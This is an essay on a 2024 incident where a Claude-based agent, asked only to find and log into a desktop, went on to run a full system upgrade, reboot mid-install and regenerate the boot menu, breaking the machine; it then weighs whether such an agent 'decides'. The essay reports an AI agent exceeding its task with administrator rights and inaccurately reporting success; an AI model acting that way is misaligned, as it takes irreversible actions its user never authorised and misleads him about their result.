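# Does an AI agent that runs administration commands decide anything?

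## What did the agent do, and how does a language model come to issue a command?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it, one small piece at a time. An AI agent is such a model inside a second, ordinary program, called the scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. Agents write software, edit files and administer computers, often while nobody watches. People tend to describe this work with verbs they would use for a colleague, such as "tried", "noticed" and "decided".

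People disagree about whether an agent literally decides anything. Some think it more or less does, since it settles on one course of action where others were open and changes course when something goes wrong. Others hold that a language model only completes patterns, producing the continuation that resembles training text in similar contexts, whatever the consequences. On this view, a command that wipes a disk is one more continuation. The dispute matters in practice because the people who have to foresee and limit what agents do need to know what kind of system they are dealing with.

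A small accident in September 2024 is a convenient case to argue over because it did little harm and almost all of it is on record.

### One evening's session

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, wrote the agent himself. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which reprints much of a report from The Register, says the scaffold was a few hundred lines of Python around Claude, Anthropic's language model. Shlegeris described the incident on X on 30 September 2024, and Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates* quotes much of his post. He did not know the local address of his desktop computer, so he asked the agent to find the machine and log in. Then he walked away and forgot about it. When he came back ten minutes later, the agent had logged in and carried on working.

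Shlegeris also put the terminal record of the whole session online as *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024), under his username on the code-sharing site GitHub. The log shows errors in some of the press coverage and includes some details that his post left out.

It opens with the standing instructions, which Shlegeris had written in advance and the model reads before any request. He told the model to put a single command in almost every message, to skip explanations, and not to wait for his approval: "if there's a way to continue without user assistance, just continue". The model had to ask before emailing people, but not before installing software. Once it seemed to have finished, it was to look for a way to test whether it had succeeded. The scaffold cut off any command that ran for more than 15 seconds.

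In a one-line request, Shlegeris asked the agent to ssh, as the user "buck", to the computer on the local network that accepted such connections. (Ssh is the standard program for logging in to another computer over a network and running commands there.) According to the log, the agent first connected to a server he had not meant, though The Register reported that this attempt failed. He typed a correction, then nothing more until the desktop had stopped working.

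The search took about ten commands. Several network scans hit the 15-second limit. A sweep of all 254 possible addresses got an answer only from the laptop. The model then wrote that it must have the wrong range of addresses, but a command it ran to check showed that the range was right. Next it checked every address for an open ssh port and found one. It didn't need a password because the laptop held the right keys, and the account had administrator rights on the desktop. On login, at 18:52:39, the desktop printed the usual banner of Ubuntu, a common version of the Linux operating system. The banner showed that 227 updates were ready to install.

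At this point the agent had done what Shlegeris asked. He told The Register that he had expected it to find the machine and then stop.

In its next message, the model reported the successful login and went on to "check some basic information about the system". The agent ran separate commands to print the operating system version, the free disk space and how long the machine had been running. It looked for Docker, a tool for running programs in isolation, and ran Docker's test program. It then looked at memory, running processes and the system log. The tenth command after the login asked for pending updates from apt, the program that installs and updates software on Ubuntu, and returned a long list. The model wrote that a full upgrade would be best, added that this might require a restart, and checked that the machine was idle and that nobody else was using it. About a minute after the login,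 the thirteenth command started the upgrade, which would replace 268 packages and add 8, including a new kernel, the core of the operating system.

### Impatience, and two reboots

Shlegeris wrote that the agent then "got impatient with apt" and investigated why it was taking so long. The bshlgrs log does contain something that looks like impatience. The scaffold cut the connection after 15 seconds, but apt kept running on the desktop. The agent tried again with a faulty command, then started a second upgrade in the background alongside the first. Over the next five minutes it issued roughly forty commands, nearly all to check on the upgrade. It looked at the process list, the disk and one log file after another, and it wrote, stopped and restarted a small monitoring script.

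Much of this has a mechanical cause. The model repeatedly wrote that it would wait a bit longer and check again, but the command that followed was simply another check. The scaffold runs each command at once and the next turn comes seconds later, so writing about waiting caused no delay unless the message also included a command to sleep. Three of the checks are timed 18:54:13, 18:54:26 and 18:54:48. The 15-second limit made things worse, because no single command could run long enough to monitor the upgrade until it finished.

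The log also shows a step that Shlegeris's post does not mention and that probably did the damage. Just before 19:00, when the installation had reached the new kernel's files, the model wrote that interrupting it then could leave the system in an inconsistent state. In the same message, it gave the user the command to reboot afterwards and warned him to run it only once he was certain that the upgrade was complete. But no user was at the keyboard, and the scaffold did not distinguish between commands to run immediately and commands offered as advice. It had already run several that the model had given the user for later. When a message contained two commands, the log shows output from the last one, which in this message was the reboot. No output follows it, so it is not quite certain that the scaffold ran the command. However, the desktop refused the next connection, and when it came back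 it had been running for one minute. A commenter under the log quoted the warning and blamed the outcome on running every command without reading the instructions.

The machine came back up from that first reboot with its old kernel, and the model declared the upgrade complete. The agent then compared the running kernel with the files on the disk, saw that the new kernel was there but missing from the boot menu, and ran a command to regenerate the menu. The menu belongs to GRUB, the small program that starts first and loads the kernel. Shlegeris described this step as editing his GRUB configuration, though the agent did not edit any lines by hand. The command's output lists a companion file, the initrd, for each of the two older kernels but not for the new one. A Linux kernel normally loads this file in order to reach its disk. Plausibly, the early reboot had interrupted the upgrade before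 it could build the new kernel's initrd, and the new menu then made the unfinished kernel the default. This can't be confirmed from the log, which ends before anyone looked at the screen.

The model wrote that the configuration had been "successfully updated", and the agent rebooted the desktop a second time, but it never came back. After several more attempts to reach it, the model produced a message with a summary and a list of things Shlegeris might try in person, but no command, and the run ended there. He asked for one more try, which also failed.

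By his own account, Shlegeris noticed what was happening before the end. He wrote that after the change to the boot settings he was "amused enough to just let it continue". The timestamps roughly support his account. The first network scan dates from 18:50 and the boot menu changed shortly after 19:01, which fits an absence of ten minutes. Red Sky Alliance's *Don't Pipe an LLM Raw into /bin/bash* inserts an "I" into his sentence, so that Shlegeris appears to have edited the boot configuration himself, but the agent ran that command.

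### From text to command

The whole session came out of a short cycle, which goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles one long text. It holds the standing instructions, the request, every message the model has written so far and the output of every command.
2. The model reads this text as a sequence of tokens, units that are each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one.
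3. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the token after that, and so on until it produces a marker that ends the message.
4. The scaffold searches the finished message for a command between two agreed tags. If it finds one, it runs the command, adds the output to the text and goes back to the beginning.
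5. If it finds no command, it hands the keyboard back to the user.

The model's weights, its internal settings, do not change while the agent works. Only the text carries over from one turn to the next. The agent can "remember" that an upgrade is under way because the earlier words and command output are still in the text the model reads.

That text also includes the model's own sentences, which come before the command. Shlegeris had asked for commands without explanation where possible, but the model wrote an explanatory sentence before nearly every one. After it has written "let's check if there are any pending system updates", a command that lists updates is by far the most likely continuation. Researchers use the term "chain of thought" for reasoning that a model writes before its answer or next command. The sentences in this log contain little reasoning, but they affect the next token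 in the same way.

Step 2 rests on a simple formula. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$, the temperature, is a number that the operator of the model sets. A low temperature concentrates nearly all the probability on the top candidate. A higher one gives the others more of a chance. The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in view.

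Just after the login, the model has written that the connection succeeded, and the next token is due. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Now" has a probability of 60%, "Let" 25%, "If" 10%, and the marker that ends the message 5%. The sampling routine draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.60 yields "Now", and the message probably continues with a look around the system. A draw of 0.88 yields "If", as in "If you need anything else, just ask", and the message probably ends without a command. A draw of 0.97 ends the message immediately. "Let" could lead to either outcome ("Let's check", "Let me know"). The same model with the same instructions and the same login might therefore have stopped there if the random number had been different. Shlegeris published one run, which isn't enough to tell how likely the agent was to stop.

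### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the scores in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure computes the penalty $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The penalty is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one given 1%. Over an enormous number of these adjustments, the model learns spelling, grammar, facts, and a good deal about what people type into a Linux terminal after they log in. One reader in the Slashdot discussion remarked that installation guides routinely include instructions to run apt commands. A model trained to predict text would learn such commands from those guides.

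A pretrained model continues any text it is given, so it may respond to a question with three more questions. In instruction tuning, the developers train the model further on examples of requests with suitable replies, and it learns to respond as a helpful assistant would. The model can still be trained to predict the next token, as before, but on different examples.

In reward training, or reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and a person or a program scores the result. The procedure then raises the probability of whatever scored well and lowers the probability of the rest. The right answer doesn't need to appear in any text beforehand. After this stage, a model may write a command because such commands led to high scores, even where they would be unusual in the pretraining text. However much of an agent's conduct comes from each stage, the loop works the same way, because all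 the stages adjust the same weights and the model still produces a list of probabilities for the next token.

### The chance of stopping

Shlegeris was surprised mainly that the agent carried on after it had found the computer. "Decided to continue" suggests that at some moment the agent had the option of stopping and turned it down, but the loop can continue without such a moment.

At every turn, the model has some probability $s$ of writing a message without a command. This is the sum of the probabilities of all such messages. If $s$ were the same at every turn, the agent would still be acting after $n$ turns in a fraction $(1-s)^n$ of runs. In the table below, the values of $s$ are invented and the other figures are calculated exactly from them. The columns are for ten turns, the thirteen commands from the login to the start of the upgrade, and the roughly seventy commands the agent issued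 between the login and its final message.

| Chance of stopping at each turn | Still acting after 10 turns | After 13 | After 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 1% | practically never |
| 5% | 60% | 51% | 3% |
| 1% | 90% | 88% | 49% |

A modest difference in the chance of stopping at each turn makes a large difference to how far the agent gets. The upgrade very rarely happens if that chance is 30%, but at 5% it happens in about half of runs, provided the agent heads in that direction at all. A run as long as the real one would be rare even at 5%, so if the chance was constant, it was probably closer to 1%.

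The chance that the model would write a message without a command surely varied, because it depends on the whole text so far. The bshlgrs log contains plenty of text that would lower it. The standing instructions called for a command in every message unless the agent had to wait for the user. They also called for a test after the work was done, and the first look at the desktop after login can count as one. Then the upgrade started, which gave the agent a reason to check on its progress. Each check added another message ending in a command to the text, which made the next such message even more likely.

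The scaffold also kept the agent running. At least five times, the model wrote what reads like a sign-off, with a phrase such as "please let me know" and a command or two for the user to keep for later. In a chat window, the conversation would have paused there. But the scaffold stopped only when a message contained no command, and each of these messages had one between the tags. The scaffold therefore ran the command and returned the output as a new turn, and the model thanked the user for the information.

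Slashdot readers suggested that the agent may have lost its instructions, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once and a careless scaffold drops the oldest part when the space runs out. This could matter late in a long session, and this one includes very long package listings, but it cannot explain the step that surprised Shlegeris. When the agent first went beyond the request, the text consisted of the instructions, some failed scans and a login banner, a few pages in all. Another reader blamed an ambiguity in the word "secure", since securing a computer often means installing patches, but that word comes from The Register's paraphrase, and the request in the log just uses "ssh".

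So an agent can run seventy commands without ever separately choosing to carry on, as long as its chance of stopping stays low at every turn. This does not prove that it never made such a choice. The calculation takes $s$ as given, but the model has to produce that number afresh from the whole text at every turn, and the calculation doesn't show how. The model might produce a low chance of stopping because similar transcripts in its training text went on, or because it internally estimates what another command would achieve, and the table would be the same in either case.

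### Whose words are "decided" and "impatient"?

Shlegeris, the owner, used "decided" twice in the post and again in his email to The Register, where he wrote that the agent was "deciding to do a software update, which it then botched". Nothing suggests that he meant it as a technical claim, and people ordinarily talk this way about software that does things.

One Slashdot reader objected that AI does not get impatient and does not "decide" to do upgrades after completing its task, and suspected bad training. Another thought the story might be an elaborate prank. The log records the login, the unrequested upgrade and the long series of checks, which settles the doubts about the events, but it is not evidence for or against the objection to saying that an AI gets impatient or decides. A third reader joked that the agent was "just emulating a typical Linux user", which is the pattern-completion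 view.

The most careful of the sceptical commenters went through the standing instructions and asked why anyone was surprised. Shlegeris had told the agent to continue without asking and had said it needed no permission to install software, and the banner then showed it 227 available updates. This explains well why an upgrade was likely, but it is a weaker argument that the agent did not decide on one. The instructions permitted installations without requesting any, and a junior administrator with the same instructions and the same banner might also have run the upgrade. Most people would readily say that the administrator had decided to run it, and they would blame the instructions as well.

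Nobody in the exchange disputes how the agent works. Shlegeris introduced it as a wrapper around Claude "that lets it run bash commands and see their outputs", and his critics describe much the same thing in ruder terms. Both sides can accept that the model assigns probabilities to tokens, a token is drawn, the scaffold runs any text between the tags, and the output goes back into the model. They disagree about whether such a process can amount to deciding, and nobody can settle that from the log without first saying what deciding requires.

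## What does it take to decide something?

Philosophers have mostly approached deciding by studying action. Wittgenstein asked what is left over when you subtract the fact that your arm went up from the fact that you raised it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a sleeper's arm goes up because someone is tickling him. He didn't raise it, so raising an arm must involve something besides the movement. Similarly, a timer that started apt every night would have installed the same packages on Shlegeris's desktop, so if the agent decided on the upgrade, it did something that a timer doesn't do.

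### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson gave the most influential answer in 1963. He held that people act intentionally when a desire and a belief together cause what they do. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair would justify the trip, but only the first made him go, and Davidson thought that only causation could distinguish the two. He used "desire" very broadly, to include urges, social conventions and economic prejudices (quoted in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013).

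For the upgrade, the pair would be something like a preference for an up-to-date machine and a belief that apt would produce one. Just before the command, the model wrote that a full upgrade would be best, which fits this pair, and that sentence helped to cause the command. But the sentence isn't itself a preference, and the model may have written both it and the command because installation guides put such sentences and commands together. The preference would then be like Larry's cream soda, a reason that fits the action but didn't help cause it.

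Davidson also noticed that whether someone acts intentionally depends on how you describe the action. A man who flips a switch turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He does both with one movement, but he doesn't alert the burglar intentionally. Similarly, even if the agent decided to upgrade the desktop, it doesn't follow that the agent decided to disable the desktop.

Davidson himself found a problem with the theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not loosen it intentionally.

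The first reboot comes close to this, since the model had offered the command as advice for later and the scaffold very probably ran it at once. The model's output caused the reboot, but not by way of its meaning, much as the climber's thought acted by making him nervous. So the step that probably broke the machine is the one in the log that we have least reason to call the agent's decision.

### Guiding what happens

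Harry Frankfurt disagreed with Davidson. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), which Di Nucci quotes at length, he argued that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens, regardless of what came before. To guide a movement is to be ready to correct it. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with his speed and direction and never touch the controls. He is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to step in and could do so more or less effectively. Frankfurt added that whatever explains the disturbance that prompts a correction must not also explain the correction.

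The upgrade meets this standard fairly well. When the 15-second limit cut the connection, the agent started the upgrade again in the background, where the limit didn't apply. The limit caused the interruption, but the new attempt came from the model's response to it. The correction was clumsy, because it left two upgrades running at once, but Frankfurt did not require much skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that he credited even a spider walking across a table with directing its own legs.

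He did insist that the creature itself should do the guiding. When a person's pupils narrow in bright light, the adjustment is useful too, but a mechanism in the person makes it, not the person. To apply this to a language model agent, we would first have to say what corresponds to the person (the model, the character it portrays or the whole system). A later section discusses that question.

Even clear guidance isn't yet a decision. A commuter can steer all the way home, correcting constantly, without deciding anything on the road.

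### Settling a question and sticking to the answer

Mele (2013), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, defines deciding more narrowly, as a very brief mental action of forming an intention. Weighing up the options, however long it takes, isn't part of the decision. Mele also believes that uncertainty about what to do prompts every decision. On his view, people who aren't uncertain can acquire intentions without deciding anything. For example, someone who locks the front door every morning intends to lock it, and does so, without having decided to.

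The log contains no sign that the agent was unsure whether to carry on after it logged in. If Mele's definition is right, the agent did not decide to carry on, even if it is the sort of thing that can decide. The upgrade is a better candidate for a decision, because the agent first checked whether anyone else was using the machine. If finding a colleague logged in would have stopped the upgrade, then whether to upgrade was still an open question when the agent checked. We can't tell from one run whether the agent would have stopped.

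A model's probabilities over words are a different kind of thing from uncertainty about what to do. Mele distinguishes being uncertain about what to do from merely not being certain, which is true of rocks. A model can also spread its probabilities widely over words that almost all lead to the same command. For example, "Now let's look at the system" and "Let's look at the system" are different outputs but the same course of action. A random draw between them is like taking one of two identical tins from a shelf, and Mele suspects that an automatic tie-breaker handles many such cases in people.

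Some philosophers doubt that even people do anything when they decide. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, illustrates the difficulty with Harry Truman, who had to choose between dropping atomic bombs on Japan and sending in troops. Truman intended to decide what to do, but that intention couldn't steer him towards either option because he had not yet settled which to take. Galen Strawson concludes that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex. If he is right, we can't deny that an AI agent decides just because its intentions arise without its doing anything to form them.

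Shepherd thinks that people do control their decisions, through skilled deliberation. To deliberate, a system must be able to recombine ideas freely and think of things that nothing in its surroundings has just prompted. It must also do this in pursuit of a goal, because recombining ideas at random would only be mind-wandering. A language model can prompt itself through its own sentences, but the agent did little of this in the session. Most of its steps followed from the last thing on the screen. For example, it ran an upgrade after seeing a list of updates, and it checked on apt when apt printed nothing.

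Michael Bratman focused on what an intention does once someone has it, and he built his account on plans, as Ally explains in *Action, Reason and Will*. Someone who wants clean teeth and knows that dentists clean them still has to intend to go before they'll get to the dentist. A person who intends to do something treats the question of whether to do it as settled unless a new reason turns up, works out the steps, and sets aside options that would get in the way.

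By this standard the agent's record is mixed. It tried to get the new kernel into the boot menu, as someone committed to finishing the upgrade would, but it also started one upgrade on top of another, which such a person would not have done. The long run of checks is weak evidence either way, because each check could have led to the next whether or not the model had anything like a plan.

### The intentional stance

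All these accounts rely on beliefs, desires and intentions, so they need a way to tell when a system has them. Daniel Dennett based his test on prediction. You can predict what a chess program will do from the physics of its chip, from its design, or by asking what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if you can predict it reliably and compactly this way, and we don't need to find anything more inside it.

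This is stricter than it sounds. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts Dennett's view of goals and points out that a pocket calculator doesn't qualify. It doesn't seek out or maintain any state of the world, so saying that it wants the right answer predicts nothing more than saying that it does sums. Dung also follows Dennett in holding that the patterns in behaviour don't depend on who is looking.

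Two equally short assumptions predict the agent's actions in this log about equally well. One is that the agent wanted the desktop up to date. At 18:54, someone who assumed only this could have guessed the retries, the checks on progress and the attempt to get the new kernel into the boot menu. The other is that the agent continues the way such terminal sessions usually continue. The two assumptions give different predictions only where getting the job done would take something unusual, so testing them requires other situations. The later section on whether agents behave as if they pursue goals describes some.

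Dung's own remarks show that it can be hard to say which goal a system has. He writes that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This is in tension with his verdict on the calculator, because a model that computes one set of probabilities doesn't obviously seek or maintain anything either.

### Could a machine do more than seem to decide?

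John Searle rejected Dennett's approach. He distinguished real intentionality, in which a mental state is about something, from the as-if kind. We say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom, but the water isn't trying to do anything. Searle argued that if such descriptions were enough to show that something has a mind, everything in the universe would have one. In his best-known thought experiment, from 1980, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them. Searle thought that a computer doesn't understand its answers either, however well it performs.

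Dennett has a good reply about the water. Gravity and the shape of the hill completely predict its path, so saying that the water is trying adds nothing, but nobody can in practice predict a good chess program's moves from physics. The usual reply about the room is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and still understand nothing, and the dispute continues. If real and as-if intentionality can produce identical behaviour, no experiment on the agent's behaviour will tell them apart, which leaves an investigator with little to do.

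In a more recent argument in the same spirit, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model's words would have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If that is right, "a full upgrade would be best" meant nothing as the model's output, so it was not the agent's reason for anything. This would undercut the use of the log's sentences as evidence. But the agent could still have selected the upgrade for its result, just as a chess program picks moves for the positions they lead to without meaning anything by them.

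Others object that programs lack something people have, most often consciousness. Yet scientists who study decisions often describe them as unconscious. Mele discusses an experiment in which Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds ahead and with about 60% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the brain had decided before the person knew. Mele thinks they more likely detected a slight bias towards one button, but he doesn't accuse them of contradicting themselves, as he could if decisions were conscious by definition. Dung also defines agency without mentioning consciousness, though he leaves open whether some forms of agency require it.

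A person can decide something while lying still, although Davidson's theory might seem to require a body, since he wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies". Dung considers people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. They have lost much of their power to affect the world but remain agents in every other respect. The AI agent in this case was in nearly the opposite situation, with no body but with administrator rights on a real computer.

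The objection that a decider must have something at stake is harder to dismiss. Even a bacterium avoids what would damage it, but the agent lost nothing when the desktop failed to start. One reply is that people decide many things in which they have no stake, as when a referee awards a penalty in a match between teams she doesn't care about. Defenders of the objection can answer that she cares about getting the call right, or at least about her job.

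Whether the objection succeeds depends on what caring consists of. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* starts from the idea that experiences that feel good or bad represent things as to be obtained or avoided. A machine might represent an outcome as one to obtain without feeling anything about it. If deciding requires only the representation, the objection fails, but if it requires the feeling, this is the objection from consciousness again.

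### What has been claimed for AI systems?

Philosophers who write about AI have mostly asked which systems count as agents, and they use different criteria. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that it depends on how the system learned. In supervised learning, a system learns to give the right output for each example, and its output doesn't affect the next example. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs change what it encounters later, so it learns to produce outputs that bring better results later on. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents, unlike supervised learning.

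Pretraining counts as supervised learning here, because a model's guess at one token doesn't alter the text that follows it in the training data. A model with only pretraining would therefore not be an agent by Butlin's criterion, even inside a scaffold that ran its commands. Reward training could make it one. Language models like Claude go through both, so applying the criterion to the upgrade requires knowing which kind of training produced that behaviour.

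Dung thinks looking for a single criterion is a mistake, so he scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A chatbot scores low on autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and on efficacy because it only produces text. The scaffold raised both by letting the agent act on another machine with nobody at the keyboard. The agent also did some planning, at least on the surface, since it checked that the machine was idle before starting the upgrade. Its score on intentionality is the most doubtful. Dung says it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them, but the log contains hardly any such reflection.

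Within goal-directedness, Dung draws a distinction that matters a good deal here. A system under goal-directed control works out what each action would lead to and how good that would be:

$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the system takes action $a$, and $V(o)$ is the value of that outcome. The system picks the action with the highest $Q$. A system under habitual control has learned a value for the action itself and doesn't use the outcome to choose.

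Suppose an updated, working desktop is worth 10, a broken one is worth −100, and leaving the machine alone is worth 0. If an upgrade has a 5% chance of breaking the machine, upgrading is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the system upgrades. Then the owner says he has little use for the updates, which lowers the value of a successful upgrade to 2. Upgrading is now worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1, so a goal-directed system leaves the machine alone. A habitual system still has 4.5 stored for "upgrade" and keeps upgrading until enough poor results have lowered that value. Psychologists test animals in the same way, by making a food unattractive and then seeing whether a rat that learned to press a lever for it presses less.

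According to Dung, Butlin has argued elsewhere that systems act for reasons if they learn by reinforcement and use a model of their environment in this way. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, and that a reason has to be a reason for the system itself. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is closer to Butlin's view, since it defines agency by a system's ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions, whether the system is a brain or a machine.

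Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question differently, asking whether a language model has internal representations of the world and, separately, whether it has dispositions to act. The separation is useful because a system could, like a library, store a great deal about Linux without tending to do anything with it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from the human writing it draws on, but they also discuss cases that are hard to explain unless the model has attitudes of its own. The library comparison fits an agent less well than a chatbot, because an agent also runs commands such as apt.

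Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that agents built on language models have what he calls functional free will. His three conditions, as ZME Science describes them, are that the system acts from intentions, that it has more than one course of action open to it, and that its own states cause what it does. On his account, internal mechanisms such as deliberation and foresight are enough to give a system options, even if its behavior is subject to cause and effect. He found that Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional military drone both met the conditions.

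Martela argues that to understand and predict such agents, "we need to assume they have free will" (quoted in The Debrief). List (2025) argues similarly in *Can AI systems have free will?* that AI systems can have free will only in a pragmatic sense, when we have good explanatory reasons to see them as choosing and controlling their actions. A follower of Dennett can accept such a useful assumption as true if it predicts better than its rivals. A fictional drone can't provide evidence that it does, because the drone's behaviour is made up. "Free will" also usually suggests moral responsibility, which Martela's conditions, as stated, don't establish.

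### "It is only computing probabilities"

A language model only computes probabilities for the next token, as the account of the loop in the previous section shows. Many people would conclude that it therefore decides nothing, but that conclusion needs a further premise, and it is not obvious what that premise should be.

Some things made of simple mechanical steps can decide. Each neuron in Truman's brain fired or didn't according to the signals that reached it, and a full account of his brain in those terms would not mention Japan, but few people infer that he decided nothing. Frankish (2024) similarly observes in *What are large language models doing?* that neural mechanisms of some sort produce what we say. A low-level description of a system doesn't settle which higher-level descriptions are also true of it.

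Perhaps the premise is that a random draw can't be a decision. But few sceptics would change their minds if Shlegeris had set the temperature low enough to remove nearly all the randomness. The draw also doesn't explain why the model gave an upgrade a high probability.

Using probabilities does not rule out choosing for an outcome either. A system could choose between upgrading and leaving the machine alone by putting the values $Q$ from the example above into the formula for token probabilities in place of the scores, with a temperature of 1. It would upgrade with a probability of 99%, or 4% after the owner's remark. This system weighs consequences every time, although it only computes probabilities and draws from them.

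The version of this objection worth defending is that a language model computes the wrong probabilities, because they measure how well a continuation fits the text so far and don't depend on what the command would do. If so, that would be a good reason to deny that the agent chose the upgrade for its result. But this is a claim about how a particular trained network works, and someone has to check it. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent takes evidence about both its architecture and its behaviour. Saying that a model computes probabilities provides only a little evidence about its architecture.

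The comparison with brains gives little support to the view that an agent decides things, because hurricanes also have low-level descriptions and decide nothing. It only rebuts the argument that an agent can't decide anything because it can be described at a low level.

### Four senses of "decide"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "decide" for several different things. The table separates four of them, from weakest to strongest. Davidson's theory and Dung's goal-directed control fall under selecting for a represented outcome, while Mele and Bratman are concerned with settling on a plan. Answerability is partly a moral question. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, counts an agent as morally responsible if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. Experiments can show whether the agent has the abilities that responsibility seems to require,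 but they can't settle on their own whether blame is appropriate.

| Sense of "decide" | What it takes | Evidence that the agent met it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting one of several possible outputs | More than one output had a real chance, and the process picked one | The model's probabilities at the moment of the upgrade, or reruns from that point in which the agent sometimes does something else |
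| Selecting for a represented outcome | The system represents what an action would bring about and picks the action because of it | The agent leaves the updates alone on learning that they would do harm, and finds another route when apt is unavailable; changing the represented outcome inside the model changes the command |
| Settling on a plan and holding to it | A question about what to do is open, the system closes it, and the answer shapes later steps | Signs inside the model or in its behaviour that both options were live beforehand; afterwards, the agent returns to the plan after distractions, avoids steps that conflict with it, and drops it for a good reason |
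| Choosing in a way that makes one answerable | The system can recognise its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them, and it is fair to hold it responsible | The reasons it gives match what caused the command, and criticism changes its later conduct in new situations; also a moral argument that blame is appropriate |

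## How much of the behaviour comes from training text, and how much from reward?

The pattern-completion view explains the upgrade well. Guides to setting up an Ubuntu machine often start with logging in, refreshing the list of packages and upgrading everything. Just before the agent upgraded Shlegeris's desktop, the model's context contained a login, some information about the system and a long list of available updates. An upgrade command is one of the most likely continuations of that text, so the upgrade can be explained without supposing that the agent wanted anything.

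The view also explains details that a wish for an up-to-date machine does not. That wish gives the model no reason to run Docker's test program, but guides to installing Docker usually end with it. The model also thanked the user for output he hadn't sent and, after he had left the room, gave him commands to run later. People do both all the time in online support threads, where one person suggests commands and another pastes in the results.

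Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, published the record of a similar loop, in which a 2024 model from the company Mistral worked on an exercise with git, a program for tracking versions of files. When an error message showed that the text editor vim was missing, the model responded with the standard command for refreshing the package list and installing vim. Many web pages contain that command, and the model only had to take the program's name from the error message.

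### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the pattern view its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the social harms of ever larger language models. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They argue that language pairs form, the marks or sounds, with meaning, and that a model's training data contains only the form. When people talk, they intend to communicate something, and each keeps track of what the other knows and believes. Because a language model has never shared a thought with a listener, they argue, its text rests on no such intention and no model of the world or the reader's mind. On their account, readers find the text coherent because they can't help looking for meaning in words, while the model is only "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often they go together in its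 training data.

They also considered systems in which other software steers a model's output towards certain topics or styles, and denied that this gives the output an intention. They suggested that one test is whether the system or the organisation running it is accountable for the truth of the output. By that test, Shlegeris's scaffold didn't turn Claude into something that means what it writes.

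Five years later, the point about intention has held up better than other parts of the argument because it doesn't depend on how well models perform. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a closely related argument that model outputs are meaningless.

Output may seem coherent because readers supply a meaning that isn't there. This explanation works less well for agents, because whether a command succeeds doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. The agent's scan for open ssh ports worked because the command was correct, and its first attempt to restart the upgrade failed because that command was faulty.

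The weakest step is the inference from what the training data contains to what a model can have learned. Records of terminal sessions are also only form, but their contents depend on how Linux works, and a network that captured some of that would predict them better. We need experiments to find out whether networks do capture it. Bender and colleagues did cite experiments in which models passed tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. But those models, such as BERT, predate extensive training on success at tasks.

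### What the agent could not have recalled

People who say that a command "comes from the training data" may mean that the model memorised it character by character. They may mean that the model learned a procedure from many texts and applied it to a machine that none of them described. Or they may mean that the behaviour comes only from text, and not from reward or anything like a goal.

The upgrade command is a few words long and appears all over the web, so the model had surely memorised it, as most Linux administrators have. But memory alone couldn't have produced the session, because much of what the agent did depended on facts about one home network on one evening.

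| Step | What training text could supply | What only that evening's output could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the desktop | The form of an ssh command | Which of 254 addresses had an open ssh port |
| Starting the upgrade | The apt commands, and the custom of running them after a login | That updates were pending and nobody else was using the machine |
| Restarting it in the background | The usual remedy when a connection drops during a long job | That this connection had dropped |
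| Regenerating the boot menu | The command that does it | That the new kernel was on the disk but missing from the menu |

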